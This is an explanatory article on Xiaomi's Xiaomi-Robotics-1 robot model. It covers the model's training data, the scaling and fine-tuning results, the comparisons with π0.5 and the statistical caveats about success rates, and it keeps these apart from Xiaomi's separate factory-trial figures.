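# Xiaomi-Robotics-1: benchmark results, real-robot tests and the reports of Xiaomi's robots in a car factory

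## The model, the kinds of test and the two announcements of July 2026

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a neural network that controls robots from camera images and written instructions. Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones, household appliances and electric cars, published a technical report on it on 16 July 2026, with tests on real robots and on four simulated benchmarks. On 14 July, the company had announced that humanoid robots in its car factory were loading nuts with 98% success, one percentage point below human workers, as TechNode reported in *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). That figure does not come from the technical report, which contains no factory trial. The robots in the report put away shoes, load laundry and refill a printer.

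The two announcements are easy to confuse, and someone who read the coverage of both in one week could reasonably have taken 98% for the new model's test score. Christa's *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* put the factory figure and two new AI models in the same short summary. On 19 July, three days after the model came out, the French technology site Clubic published *Ce robot de Xiaomi travaille presque aussi bien qu'un humain en usine* (2026), which translates as "This Xiaomi robot works almost as well as a human in the factory". The figures under that headline come from the factory.

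### February to November 2026

- February: Xiaomi published *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), the paper on its earlier robot model, and released the trained network with it.
- 2 March: Xiaomi announced its first factory trial, three hours of nut loading. ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026) lists Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and a touch-based model called TacRefineNet as the main technology behind it. Lei Jun, Xiaomi's founder and chief executive, spoke of large numbers of humanoids in its plants within five years, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026).
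- 14 July: Lei posted the new factory figures, which also covered two new jobs, sorting panels and folding bins. The post is the subject of 凤凰网科技's *雷军谈小米机器人汽车工厂“实习”* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Phoenix.
- 16 July: Xiaomi published the technical report on Xiaomi-Robotics-1. On the accompanying project page, Xiaomi (2026) calls it a "ready-to-use robot foundation model", meaning a general model that developers can adapt to many jobs.
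- 5 August: Xiaomi released the model openly, TechNode reported, with code for post-training, deployment and the benchmark tests.
- 19 August: Xiaomi showed a new humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing. The robotics business still had no outside revenue and was working on prototypes and internal validation, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026).
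- 3 November: Xiaomi announced a first eight-hour factory shift and, separately, a household pilot at a site called Xiaomi Youth Apartments. The household system builds on Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and has worked through more than 50 tasks in three rooms over more than half an hour, as Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) relates.

Xiaomi itself linked the older model to the factory in March and the newer one to an apartment in November. Another Phoenix (凤凰网) report, *小米机器人“双线突破”* (2026), covers the November announcement in more detail but does not name a model for the eight-hour shift.

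### From pictures to movements

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The paper on Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the earlier model, says that the network receives the current images, the instruction and the robot's proprioceptive state (roughly, the positions of its joints), and returns an "action chunk", a short sequence of movements for two arms. The robot carries out those movements, the cameras supply new images, and the network produces the next chunk. A job that lasts several minutes therefore requires many short predictions, and one bad prediction can be enough to make the robot drop the object or jam the door.

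The new model has two parts. The first is Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained on images and text. It lets the new model recognise a shoe and understand the word "shoe". The second is a smaller network, joined to Qwen3-VL, that generates the action chunks. Xiaomi built the model in three sizes, with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The technical report labels these sizes 2B, 5B and 10B.

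As a control, Xiaomi also trained a version that started from plain Qwen3-VL and skipped the first training stage, which teaches movement. This version could already recognize objects, but it had not learned to produce movements before the second stage. The difference in performance between it and the full model is a fairly direct measure of what the first stage contributes.

### Where the training data came from

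Language models can learn from much of the public internet, but no comparable collection of robot movements exists. The usual way to build one is teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through each task. According to The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models*, this is slow and expensive, and it tends to produce data on the same few tasks in the same few rooms.

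Xiaomi mostly collected data without robots at this stage. People did ordinary tasks with handheld grippers fitted with cameras, and the devices recorded video and the grippers' movements. Researchers call these recordings UMI data, after the original device, the Universal Manipulation Interface. People can record this data in a kitchen, in a shop or on a factory floor without bringing a robot there.

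Pre-training, the first stage, used over 100,000 hours of these recordings, or more than eleven years of continuous footage. They come from over 1,700 settings, including homes, commercial premises, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. According to The Decoder, the collection covers more than 260 tasks in 2.4 million episodes, so the average episode lasts about two and a half minutes.

The recordings also needed text descriptions, but 100,000 hours was too much to label by hand. Xiaomi cut the recordings into clips of fixed length and had a vision-language model describe how the gripper and the objects it touched changed between the beginning and end of each clip. A description might say, for example, that a bottle has moved from the table to a refrigerator shelf. Labeling the whole collection took about two weeks, according to The Decoder. During training, the network is given the scene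 and the description and has to produce the movement that causes the described change.

Post-training, the second stage, prepares the model for the way people usually give instructions, such as "put the bottle in the fridge", and for actual robots, whose arms are built and move differently from a gripper in a human hand. It uses more than 10,000 hours of data, according to TechNode, and most of it comes from real robots. Xiaomi collected over 7,200 of those hours itself in real homes, on jobs such as tidying a sofa, sorting a shoe cabinet and putting away kitchenware. The rest consists of robot recordings published by other groups, which Xiaomi filtered, and UMI recordings to which people had added instructions by hand.

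Xiaomi calls this "a modest amount of real-robot data". It is small compared with the 100,000 hours, but it would still take one robot 900 eight-hour days to collect, so the training method reduces the need for robot time without removing it. The Decoder describes these robots as wheeled machines and two-armed systems, whereas the factory trials use humanoids.

Xiaomi measured progress during pre-training by "validation action error", the gap between the movements the model predicts and those a person made in recordings kept out of training. This error fell steadily as data and model size grew, although with the smallest amounts of data it began to rise again late in training. The measurement involves no robot, so a lower error suggests, but does not prove, that robots will perform better. Xiaomi also tested how data and model size affect real robots, but only with models pre-trained on at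 most 20,000 hours, a fifth of the full collection.

### What each kind of test can show

An out-of-the-box test runs the model as it stands after post-training, with no further training for the task or the place. Xiaomi did this with four household jobs: storing shoes, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. All four jobs occur in the post-training data, but the places and the particular objects were new to the model. The test therefore helps show whether a trained skill carries over to a new home, but reveals little about how the robot would handle a job it was never trained on. Xiaomi's comparisons here are between versions of its own model with different amounts of pre-training data and different numbers of parameters.

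For new tasks, Xiaomi used fine-tuning, or further training on demonstrations of a particular task or group of tasks. It chose four tasks that it had kept out of its own robot data: packing a phone into its box, refilling a printer, loading a washing machine and packing a set of named objects. The model trained on 36 hours of demonstrations in total, or 144 hours in a second version of the experiment. Xiaomi also gave the tasks to Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and to an outside model, π0.5, a VLA that the American company Physical Intelligence published in April 2025. A good result shows that the model learns quickly from few examples. Xiaomi followed the official public procedure for π0.5, but the comparison still depends on how well it fine-tuned and tested that model.

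Simulation replaces the robot and the room with software. This makes attempts cheap and lets different research groups run the same tasks under the same rules, which is why the simulated benchmarks compare many models while the real-robot tests have two competitors. But simulated objects only approximate real ones, especially where things touch, bend or slip. For three of the four benchmarks, RoboCasa, RoboCasa365 and VLABench, Xiaomi first trained the model on the benchmark's own demonstrations, so those scores don't show how it performs without that training.

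On a production line, the robot does one job at one station for hours. It has to finish within the cycle time, the time the line allows for one unit, which is 76 seconds at its fastest in Xiaomi's factory. Reliability matters much more than handling variety. The natural comparison is with the person who would otherwise do the job, and Xiaomi makes that comparison for the nut task. A robot could be excellent at this work and useless in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the reverse is just as possible. Factory and household percentages are therefore not directly comparable, even when the same company reports both in the same week.

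### Reading the percentages

Most of the results are success rates, meaning the share of attempts in which the robot completed the whole task, with no credit for partial completion.

A progress score gives partial credit. In the phone-packing task, for example, the robot earns 10 points for grasping the phone, 10 for placing it in the box, 30 for grasping the instruction manual, 10 for placing the manual, 10 for grasping the lid and 30 for closing it. A robot that does everything except close the lid scores 70% for progress but does not count as a success. Progress scores help distinguish a model that fails at the last step from one that never gets started, but they depend on how someone chose to weight the steps. In the laundry task, every step earns 20 points, although opening the washing machine door may well be harder than some of the others.

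The factory figures are harder to interpret because Xiaomi has published less about how it counts successes. After the March trial, TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) pointed out that the company had not said whether its figure included partial completions or how often operators had stepped in. Operator intervention also matters for the July figures. 中华网's *小米机器人工厂实习新进展 成功率显著提升* (2026), a Chinese news report on the bin-folding station, says staff can take over a robot remotely when a failure would be dangerous or irreversible. The success rate therefore depends on whether a rescued attempt counts as a failure.

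Then there is luck. A robot that would succeed 80% of the time in the long run will sometimes manage nine out of ten and sometimes six. Sampling error is the uncertainty in a success rate that comes from the limited number of attempts. If $p$ is the success rate, written as a fraction, and $n$ is the number of attempts, its usual size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, $p$ is 0.8, $n$ is 10, and the formula gives an error of about 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The true rate will usually lie within twice that distance of the measured one, so it could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. At the same success rate, the error falls to 4 points with 100 attempts and to under 1 point with 2,400.

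Xiaomi gave each model 10 attempts per task in the fine-tuning tests, while the RoboCasa benchmark prescribes 100 attempts at each of 24 tasks, or 2,400 in all. A lead of two percentage points can therefore be meaningful in RoboCasa, but even a large lead on a single fine-tuned task may be chance. The standard error of the gap between two models is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If one robot succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts and another in 5, the gap is 30 points and its standard error is about 20, so the result is only suggestive. Pooling several tasks reduces the error because it raises the number of attempts.

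The formula is unreliable when the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. It gives an error of zero for ten successes in ten attempts, even though a robot that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. This is reasonable when someone resets the scene before each attempt, but less so on a production line, where a worn fingertip that spoils one nut will probably spoil the next.

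## Household tasks in places the robot had not seen

Xiaomi's out-of-the-box test had four jobs: putting shoes away in a cabinet, packing a bag, organising a table and tidying a sofa. The bag was a school bag, according to a launch-day report on the Phoenix portal, 凤凰网. Post-training had covered all four jobs, including with other shoe cabinets, so only the rooms and objects in the test were new.

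The real-robot experiments on scale used new environments but no new tasks. In November, however, 凤凰网 repeated a description of the model as improving steadily with scale in both unseen environments and unseen tasks.

The models in this test also differ from the finished Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Xiaomi pre-trained them on at most about 20,000 hours of UMI data (recordings from handheld grippers) because its computing budget was limited. For post-training, it used a varied sample of its own 7,200 hours of robot recordings to reduce overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and gets worse at new ones.

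### The effect of pre-training data

Xiaomi pre-trained four versions of the 5B model on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the 20,000 hours, then gave them all the same post-training. A fifth version, the control, started from plain Qwen3-VL without this pre-training.

| UMI data in pre-training (5B model) | Success rate over the four jobs |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 5,000 hours | between 53% and 69% |
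| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

An eighth of the data was enough to double the success rate. Results on the shoe job changed most. The version without movement pre-training failed every attempt, while the version with 20,000 hours succeeded in 75%. If the overall rate is a plain average of the four jobs, the version without pre-training must have averaged about 35% on the other three. Xiaomi observes that pre-training helped most with "contact-rich" work, in which the robot has to push, slide or press things against one another.

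It isn't obvious that recordings made without a robot should help a robot at all, since a person's arm and a robot's arm move differently. Part of the answer lies in how Xiaomi writes down a movement. Let $T_t$ be the position and orientation of the gripper now, measured from the robot's base, and $\hat{T}_{t+i}$ the position and orientation it should have $i$ steps later. The network has to predict

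$$a_{t+i} = T_t^{-1}\,\hat{T}_{t+i}$$

which is the target as seen from the gripper itself: a little forward, say, with a slight turn to the left. The base drops out of the description, and so does the arm. Xiaomi also lined up the axes of all the grippers, so that "forward" produces the same numbers on a handheld device and on any of its robots. A handheld gripper has no wheels or waist, however, so the network must learn to steer those from robot recordings during post-training.

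The jump from 26% to 75% may overstate what pre-training would add in other circumstances, for two reasons. The version without it had to learn movement from scratch during the same post-training that only adapted the others, and it might have caught up somewhat with more time. Xiaomi also post-trained on only a sample of its robot data, and pre-training might have mattered less with all 7,200 hours. Neither reason explains the climb from 53% to 75%, because every version in that range had some movement pre-training.

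The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models when training robots* notes that in April, critics of π0.7, a later model from Physical Intelligence, objected that it might be recalling similar training examples where the company claimed generalisation. The same doubt applies to Xiaomi's model, and it grows as people record more homes, because it becomes more likely that one of them closely resembles the test room. This hardly matters to someone who just wants the shoes put away, but it matters a great deal for predicting what the robot will do in a room unlike any in the data. Xiaomi could have measured how closely each test room resembled its nearest match in the training data, but the technical report contains no such comparison.

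### A fifth of the headline data

The best-known number about Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is its 100,000 hours of pre-training data, and readers could easily assume that the 75% result came from all of that data. The Decoder reported the rise from about 25% to 75% without mentioning the smaller collection. *10万小时训出“开箱即用”机器人基座模型，小米国内率先验证具身智能Scaling Law* (辛, 2026), on the Chinese technology site IT168, correctly gave the tested range as 2,500 to 20,000 hours but credited the 100,000 hours with confirming a "scaling law" for robots, as did 凤凰网. A scaling law is a regular relation between a model's performance and its amount of training data or number of parameters.

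The technical report has no real-robot experiment comparing 20,000 hours of recordings with 100,000, and the finished model has no published score on the four household jobs. It may well do better than 75%, since performance was still rising at 20,000 hours, but that extrapolates over a fivefold increase in data. The experiments do support the decision to collect more recordings.

The results also leave open whether the improvement came from more hours of data or more variety. Xiaomi concludes that developers should prioritize large and diverse collections, which sounds sensible, but it varied only the amount of data. A test of diversity would compare, for instance, 10,000 hours from a hundred homes with 10,000 hours from a thousand.

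Both Chinese reports present the study as the first systematic check of a robot scaling law in China. Other groups had also worked in this area. Xiaomi cites *RDT2*, a paper by Liu and colleagues from earlier in 2026 that, according to its subtitle, studies "the scaling limit of UMI data". It also cites GEN-0 and GEN-1, two models from the company Generalist, among earlier work that used portable recording devices.

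### Predicting a person's next movement

Before any robot moved, Xiaomi measured each network's validation action error on recordings kept out of training. It is a mean squared error:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(\hat{a}_j - a_j)^2$$

$a_j$ is a number describing part of the person's actual movement, $\hat{a}_j$ is the network's prediction of it, and $N$ is how many such numbers there are. Because the errors are squared, one error of four centimetres counts as much as sixteen errors of one centimetre.

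The network makes its prediction by a method called flow matching. It starts from random numbers and corrects them in five equal steps:

$$a^{\tau+0.2} = a^{\tau} + 0.2\,v$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished movement) and $v$ is the network's estimate, given the images and the instruction, of the direction in which a sensible movement lies. Different random starts can lead to different movements. That is useful, because there is usually more than one good way to pick up a cushion. It also means that the error can never reach zero: if the person grasped the left corner and the network chose the right, the score is poor although the cushion would have ended up in the same place.

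With 2,500 and 5,000 hours of data, the error fell at first and then rose, the usual sign of overfitting, and Xiaomi stopped those two runs early. With 10,000 and 20,000 hours it fell throughout, and faster with 20,000. Even so, training on 2,500 hours raised the robots' score from 26% to 53%, so a network can evidently learn a lot from a small collection before it overfits.

Xiaomi then trained the 2B, 5B and 10B models on the same 20,000 hours. Larger models made smaller errors, but model size made less difference than the amount of data. Xiaomi suggests that a few billion parameters may already be enough to absorb this collection, which would make data the main bottleneck.

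### Whether size mattered less on real robots

The Decoder put this finding in its headline and wrote that the same pattern appeared with physical robots, but the robot results don't support that very well. After the same post-training, the 2B model succeeded in 61% of attempts, the 5B model in 75% and the 10B model in 79%.

Per doubling, a larger network helped at least as much as more data did on these four jobs. Going from 2.6 to 10.5 billion parameters, which is two doublings, added 18 points, or 9 per doubling. Going from 2,500 to 20,000 hours of data, which is three doublings, added 22 points, or about 7 per doubling. This comparison leaves out the 26% result, which would make data look far stronger, because it came from a model with no movement data and no experiment on size can have an equivalent of zero. Xiaomi calls data and size "complementary" in discussing the robot results.

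The step from 2B to 5B added 14 points to the overall rate, while the step from 5B to 10B added only 4. Those 4 points seem to come almost entirely from the shoe task, which went from 58% with the smallest model to 75% and then 92%. Sofa tidying slipped from 80% to 77% between the two larger models. If the overall rate is a plain average, the 17-point rise on shoes adds just over 4 points to it, and bag packing and table organisation can have risen by only about a point each. These results give little basis for choosing between the 5B and 10B models for general tidying, except for shoes.

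### Do the gains level off?

Xiaomi has described the trend in three slightly different ways. On the project page, it writes that the gains "show no signs of saturation" and that success rises "steadily and predictably". In its post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it writes that there is "no clear sign" of saturation. In the technical report, it writes "no sign of saturation" but acknowledges in the same sentence that the gains become smaller as the collection grows.

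The gain per hour of recordings fell quickly. The first 2,500 hours added 27 points, the next 7,500 added 16, and the last 10,000 added 6. On average, an extra point took about 90 hours of recordings in the first stage, about 470 in the second and nearly 1,700 in the third. This makes each further point more expensive for a company that pays people to record themselves.

The robots failed in 47% of attempts after 2,500 hours of pre-training, in 31% after 10,000 and in 25% after 20,000. The failure rate fell by about 19% per doubling, both from 2,500 to 10,000 hours and from 10,000 to 20,000. Language models improve in a similar way, with each doubling removing a roughly constant share of the remaining error. Under this pattern, gains in percentage points shrink as success approaches 100%, so smaller gains don't by themselves indicate a ceiling. If the pattern continued, a 5B model with 100,000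 hours of pre-training would fail about 15% of the time. That estimate rests on only three measurements, and Xiaomi has published neither a fitted curve nor a robot test that could check it.

How reliable the pattern is depends on the number of attempts, which Xiaomi does not give for this test. If all three models made the same number of attempts at the shoe job, the smallest number that produces 58%, 75% and 92% is twelve, with 7, 9 and 11 successes. Twelve attempts cannot produce the 80% or 77% reported for the sofa job, where the smallest number that fits is thirty. Larger numbers are possible in both cases, but if twelve is right, the 10B model's lead over the 5B model on shoes is two successes.

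If each model made 100 attempts over the four jobs, the standard error of the gap between 69% and 75% would be about 6 points, as large as the gap itself. Xiaomi would have needed roughly 450 attempts per model to make the gap twice its standard error. The claim that gains continue up to 20,000 hours depends heavily on this last step, which may be partly luck. "No clear sign" of saturation is a fair description of the evidence, but "predictably" is too strong.

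The main result is much more certain. Even with only 40 attempts per model, the standard error of the 49-point gap between 26% and 75% would be about 10 points. Pre-training on handheld recordings clearly made these robots better at tidying unfamiliar rooms, but it is still unclear how quickly the benefit tails off.

The test included only Xiaomi's own models, so the results cannot rank Xiaomi-Robotics-1 against other companies' models. The 75% figure also means little on its own, because it depends on how cluttered the tables were and what counted as a tidy sofa. The technical report lists the scoring steps for its fine-tuning tasks but not for these four jobs. This is less of a problem for comparisons between Xiaomi's versions, provided that all of them were tested in the same rooms and scored by the same standard.

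### Longer jobs on video

Small failures add up when a robot does one household job after another. The longest household run Xiaomi has reported is the November trial in its Youth Apartments, where some of its employees live. 凤凰网 describes a robot working through a media room, a games room and a library. It swept the floor with a broom, cleared used tissues and cups from a table and straightened the sofa cushions, then looked around from the middle of the room for missed litter before leaving. According to 凤凰网, the system planned the order of work itself, from fetching tools to the final inspection.

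More than 50 tasks in a little over half an hour is well under a minute each, so many of them must have been as small as picking up a cup. The sequence is still demanding, because a robot that gets each of 50 steps right 98% of the time and can't correct itself will finish without a mistake in only 36% of attempts. This is presumably why there is a final check. Xiaomi had put the model through several more rounds of post-training before the trial, and neither report says whether any of that data came from the same apartments, so the trial can't count as a test in an unseen place. Neither report gives a success rate for it.

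The July launch included a video of a robot packing a suitcase, which takes it more than ten minutes. Xiaomi describes the job as autonomous and room-level, meaning that the robot has to move around the room as well as use its arms. On the project page, Xiaomi calls the footage "uncut". Robot videos often consist of short clips, and viewers can't tell what happened between them. A continuous recording can't have been pieced together from the successful parts of several failed attempts, and it shows that the robot can sometimes keep going long enough to finish.

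The video cannot show how often the robot succeeds. Xiaomi does not say how many times the robot tried before the run in the video, or whether the model had extra training on suitcases. A robot that finishes the job one time in five has an 89% chance of finishing it at least once in ten tries. Even if the published run was the only one, a single success is weak evidence of reliability, because a robot with a true success rate of only 30% could also succeed on its first try.

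## Learning four new tasks from a few hours of demonstrations

The household test covered tasks that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had already been trained on. The fine-tuning test used four tasks that were missing from Xiaomi's own robot data: phone packing, printer refilling, laundry loading and box packing. It compared Xiaomi-Robotics-1 with π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0.

The tasks were new to Xiaomi's robots, but the network's pre-training data may have included them. Some of the handheld recordings in that data were made in offices and industrial sites, where someone may well have refilled a printer or packed a box.

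All four tasks, including phone packing, were research tests, and neither packing task took place on a production line.

### What the robot had to do

Xiaomi divided each task into steps worth 100 points in total.

| Task | Steps and points |
|---|---|
| Phone packing | Grasp the phone (10), place it in the box (10), grasp the manual (30), place the manual (10), grasp the lid (10), close the lid (30) |
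| Printer refilling | Grasp the paper (20), complete the handover (20), insert one end into the tray (20), push the whole stack in (30), return both arms to rest (10) |
| Laundry loading | Open the washing machine door, bring the basket to it, transfer the clothes, remove the basket, close the door (20 each) |
| Box packing | Put each of five named objects in the box (20 each) |

Phone packing requires two arms to work together. Picking up the manual and closing the lid earn three times as many points as any other step, which suggests that Xiaomi expected trouble there. Printer refilling is difficult because the paper bends as the gripper moves it and has to go into a narrow tray. Laundry loading requires the robot to drive as well as reach, and the robot cannot finish the task if it cannot open the door.

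Box packing is mainly a test of language, because the robot has to match five names to five objects. If the robot handles each object correctly with probability $q$, independently of the others, it packs all five correctly with probability $q^5$. A 70% success rate on the whole task requires $q$ to be about 93%, and an 80% success rate requires about 96%.

### Results after 36 and 144 hours

The 36-hour set contains a quarter of each task's demonstrations from the full 144-hour set. It averages nine hours per task, and printer refilling has the most at 10.3 hours. One person steering one robot would take about a working week to record 36 hours and nearly four weeks to record 144. Each model attempted each task ten times after each amount of training.

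| Task | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 36 hours | π0.5, 36 hours | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 144 hours | π0.5, 144 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 70% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Printer refilling | 70% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Laundry loading | 80% | 40% | 100% | 50% |
| Box packing | 80% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 75% | 40% | 85% | 53% |

Xiaomi-Robotics-1's overall lead is unlikely to be due to chance. With 36 hours of demonstrations, it succeeded in 30 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 16, a gap of 35 points with a standard error of about 10. With 144 hours, the results were 34 and 21, which is about as strong evidence of a real difference. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also did better with 36 hours than π0.5 did with 144. This comparison is the most direct support for Xiaomi's claim that its model is "substantially more data-efficient", though the 22-point difference is only about twice its standard error.

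Results on single tasks are much less certain. In phone packing, one model succeeded 7 times and the other 3, in ten attempts each. If two equally good models had ten successes between them, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

Combining the 36-hour and 144-hour results doubles the number of attempts per task. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 then leads by 15 successes to 7 in phone packing, 13 to 4 in printer refilling and 18 to 9 in laundry loading, and all three gaps are well over twice their standard errors. In box packing, the totals are 18 and 17. The new model seems better at difficult handling and at moving around, but there is no sign that it is better at finding the right object and dropping it in a box.

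Printer refilling is also the one task where Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored lower with more data, falling from 70% to 60%, a difference of one attempt in ten. Ten attempts are too few to tell whether the extra data helped, hurt or made no difference. If the true success rate were 65% both times, the second set of ten attempts would come out worse than the first about 40% of the time. Even if the extra demonstrations had raised the true rate from 65% to 75%, the robot would still score lower nearly a quarter of the time.

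The same caution applies to the overall improvement from 75% to 85%, which is only slightly larger than its standard error. More demonstrations probably help, since π0.5 improved by a similar amount, but the experiment measures the benefit imprecisely. Two training runs on the same data can also produce somewhat different networks, and Xiaomi gives only one result for each model and amount of data, so the experiment doesn't measure this variation.

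Xiaomi-Robotics-0 did badly with 36 hours of demonstrations. It never completed the laundry task and succeeded in at most 20% of attempts at the printer task. In phone packing, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 beat it by what Xiaomi calls a substantial margin. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 averaged at most 45% across the four tasks, even if it scored 100% in box packing. With 144 hours, it reached 100% in box packing, as did the other two models. The results table on Xiaomi's project page compares only Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and π0.5.

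### How far the failed attempts got

With 36 hours of demonstrations, π0.5 had a success rate of 40% and an average progress score of 66%. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the figures were 75% and 90%. The gap between the two measures depends on where in a task the robot failed.

A robot that packed the phone successfully in three attempts out of ten would have a success rate of 30%, but its average progress would depend on how far it got in the other seven. If it did everything except close the lid each time, those failures would earn 70 points each and the average would be 79%. If it got stuck each time at picking up the manual, they would earn 20 points each and the average would be 44%.

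The calculation also works backwards. If $s$ is the success rate, $P$ the average progress and $f$ the average progress in failed attempts, then

$$P = s + (1-s)f \qquad\text{and so}\qquad f = \frac{P-s}{1-s}$$

For π0.5, $f$ is $(0.66-0.40)/0.60$, so it had completed about 43% of the task on average when it failed. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, $f$ is $(0.90-0.75)/0.25$, or 60%. The 60% figure comes from only ten failures, so the difference may be due to chance.

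With the smaller data set, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in eight of ten laundry-loading attempts and averaged 96% progress. The two failures must have earned 80 points each, so the robot missed exactly one step both times. Since the steps mostly depend on one another, the missed step was most likely closing the door at the end. π0.5 instead had trouble opening it.

### Whether the models started level

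Xiaomi trained the models on the same demonstrations, but their earlier training differed. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had already been post-trained on data that included more than 7,200 hours of recordings from Xiaomi's own wheeled and two-armed robots. For π0.5, Xiaomi started from the base model that Physical Intelligence had released and followed that company's public fine-tuning procedure, OpenPi. For Xiaomi-Robotics-0, it started from the pre-trained network.

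Xiaomi does not name the robots in the test. They were probably the same types as in its post-training data, since loading laundry needs a mobile robot with arms and Xiaomi had collected data on such machines. If so, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 only had to learn the tasks, while π0.5 also had to learn to control an unfamiliar robot from the same nine or so hours per task. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 was in between. Its training included 738 hours of Xiaomi's own recordings, but these covered only taking apart Lego structures and folding towels, which would have done little to prepare it for driving up to a washing machine.

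A model can benefit considerably from training on data from the robot it will control. In *FOMI* (2026), a paper on a force-feedback device for recording demonstrations without a robot, π0.5 succeeded in 70.5% of attempts after training on 25 demonstrations per task from the robot itself, and in 42.0% after training on 25 per task from the device. The comparison concerns fine-tuning data, so it does not measure the benefit of earlier post-training, but it suggests that a model needs some training to adapt to a robot's particular cameras and joints.

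Further training can also improve π0.5 considerably. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *SLA*, continued training its released weights on a large mixture of public robot data before adapting the model to particular tasks. Over eight test conditions on real robots, their model averaged 83.8%, 24 points above π0.5. Part of the gain may come from the paper's method of teaching the network to represent depth and position, rather than from the extra data. Still, π0.5 might have come closer to Xiaomi-Robotics-1 if Xiaomi had first post-trained it on the same 7,200 hours.

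Without that control, the experiment can only compare whole systems. Xiaomi attributes its lead to large-scale pre-training and careful post-training. Both probably contributed, but the results don't show how much each did, or how much of the lead came from familiarity with the hardware. A laboratory with the same type of robot as Xiaomi's could reasonably expect a similar advantage, though it should expect less if its robot is very different.

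Xiaomi also does not specify which of the three versions of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 it fine-tuned for this comparison. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 has 4.7 billion parameters, so it is about the same size as the 5B version and less than half the size of the 10B version. In the household test, the smallest and largest versions scored 18 points apart.

### How well Xiaomi tuned π0.5

A company has less reason to get the best out of a competitor's model than out of its own, but an earlier experiment suggests that Xiaomi can get good results from π0.5 when it has plenty of data. For *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, published in February, Xiaomi fine-tuned π0.5 by the same public procedure, with 338 hours of demonstrations for sorting Lego bricks and 400 for folding towels. Xiaomi found that π0.5 sorted the bricks about as successfully as its own model and folded about one towel per minute, compared with 1.2 for Xiaomi-Robotics-0.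 However, settings that suit hundreds of hours of demonstrations may not suit nine.

Xiaomi trained its two models to run asynchronously, so the robot continues its current movements while the network computes the next ones. In the February test, π0.5 ran synchronously, which means the robot stopped and waited during each computation. This difference probably did not cause the 35-point gap. In the Lego test, the asynchronous versions were faster but slightly less successful, because they reacted more slowly, grasped less precisely and sometimes sent bricks flying out of the workspace.

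How Xiaomi grouped the tasks could matter more. It fine-tuned Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on all four together but does not say whether it did the same with π0.5. In tests for the *UniWAM Technical Report* (2026), a paper on another mobile robot model, π0.5 did worse after training on 24 tasks from several robots at once than after separate training for each robot. The UniWAM team therefore used the separately trained versions, and for each it chose the saved copy that performed best on the real robots. If Xiaomi trained a single π0.5 for both wheeled and stationary robots, that may have put π0.5 at a disadvantage.

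The UniWAM team also recorded the starting positions of the robot and the objects once and recreated them for every model. This prevents one model from getting an easier set of attempts, which is a risk with only ten. Xiaomi does not describe how it arranged the starting positions.

Other groups' results for π0.5 vary too much to show whether Xiaomi's 40% is suspiciously low. In *FOMI*, π0.5 reached 70.5% with only about half an hour of demonstrations per task, far less than Xiaomi provided. But in *OpenWAM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured 55% on six single-arm tasks, such as stacking rings and putting blocks in a drawer, and list 12.8% on a harder set of 18 two-arm tasks. Success clearly depends heavily on the choice of task, and Xiaomi's 40% falls within the range of these results.

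### Newer opponents

By July 2026, π0.5 was fifteen months old. Physical Intelligence had since published a paper on π\*0.6, which learns from its own experience, in November 2025 and one on π0.7 in April 2026. Xiaomi cites both papers but did not test either model.

That would be a serious omission if Xiaomi could have fine-tuned them. But it is unclear whether outsiders could fine-tune either successor in July 2026, since a company can publish a paper without releasing the trained network. Later papers suggest that π0.5 was still the usual choice. Li and colleagues built on it in November. *EvoMem-VLA* (2026), an October paper on robots that need to remember earlier events, used a fine-tuned π0.5 as one of two real-robot comparisons. The other was π_MEM, a 2026 model with its own memory.

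Wang and colleagues also tested LingBot-VA, a January 2026 model from another developer that predicts future video images as well as movements. On their six single-arm tasks, it succeeded in 93 of 120 attempts, against 66 for π0.5. The lead of 22 percentage points is nearly four times its standard error, so at least one model that was already public when Xiaomi ran its comparison could beat π0.5 on some real tasks. The comparison shows that Xiaomi's model learned the four tasks in its test better than π0.5, a widely used older model, but not that it was the best model available.

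### Tests by other groups

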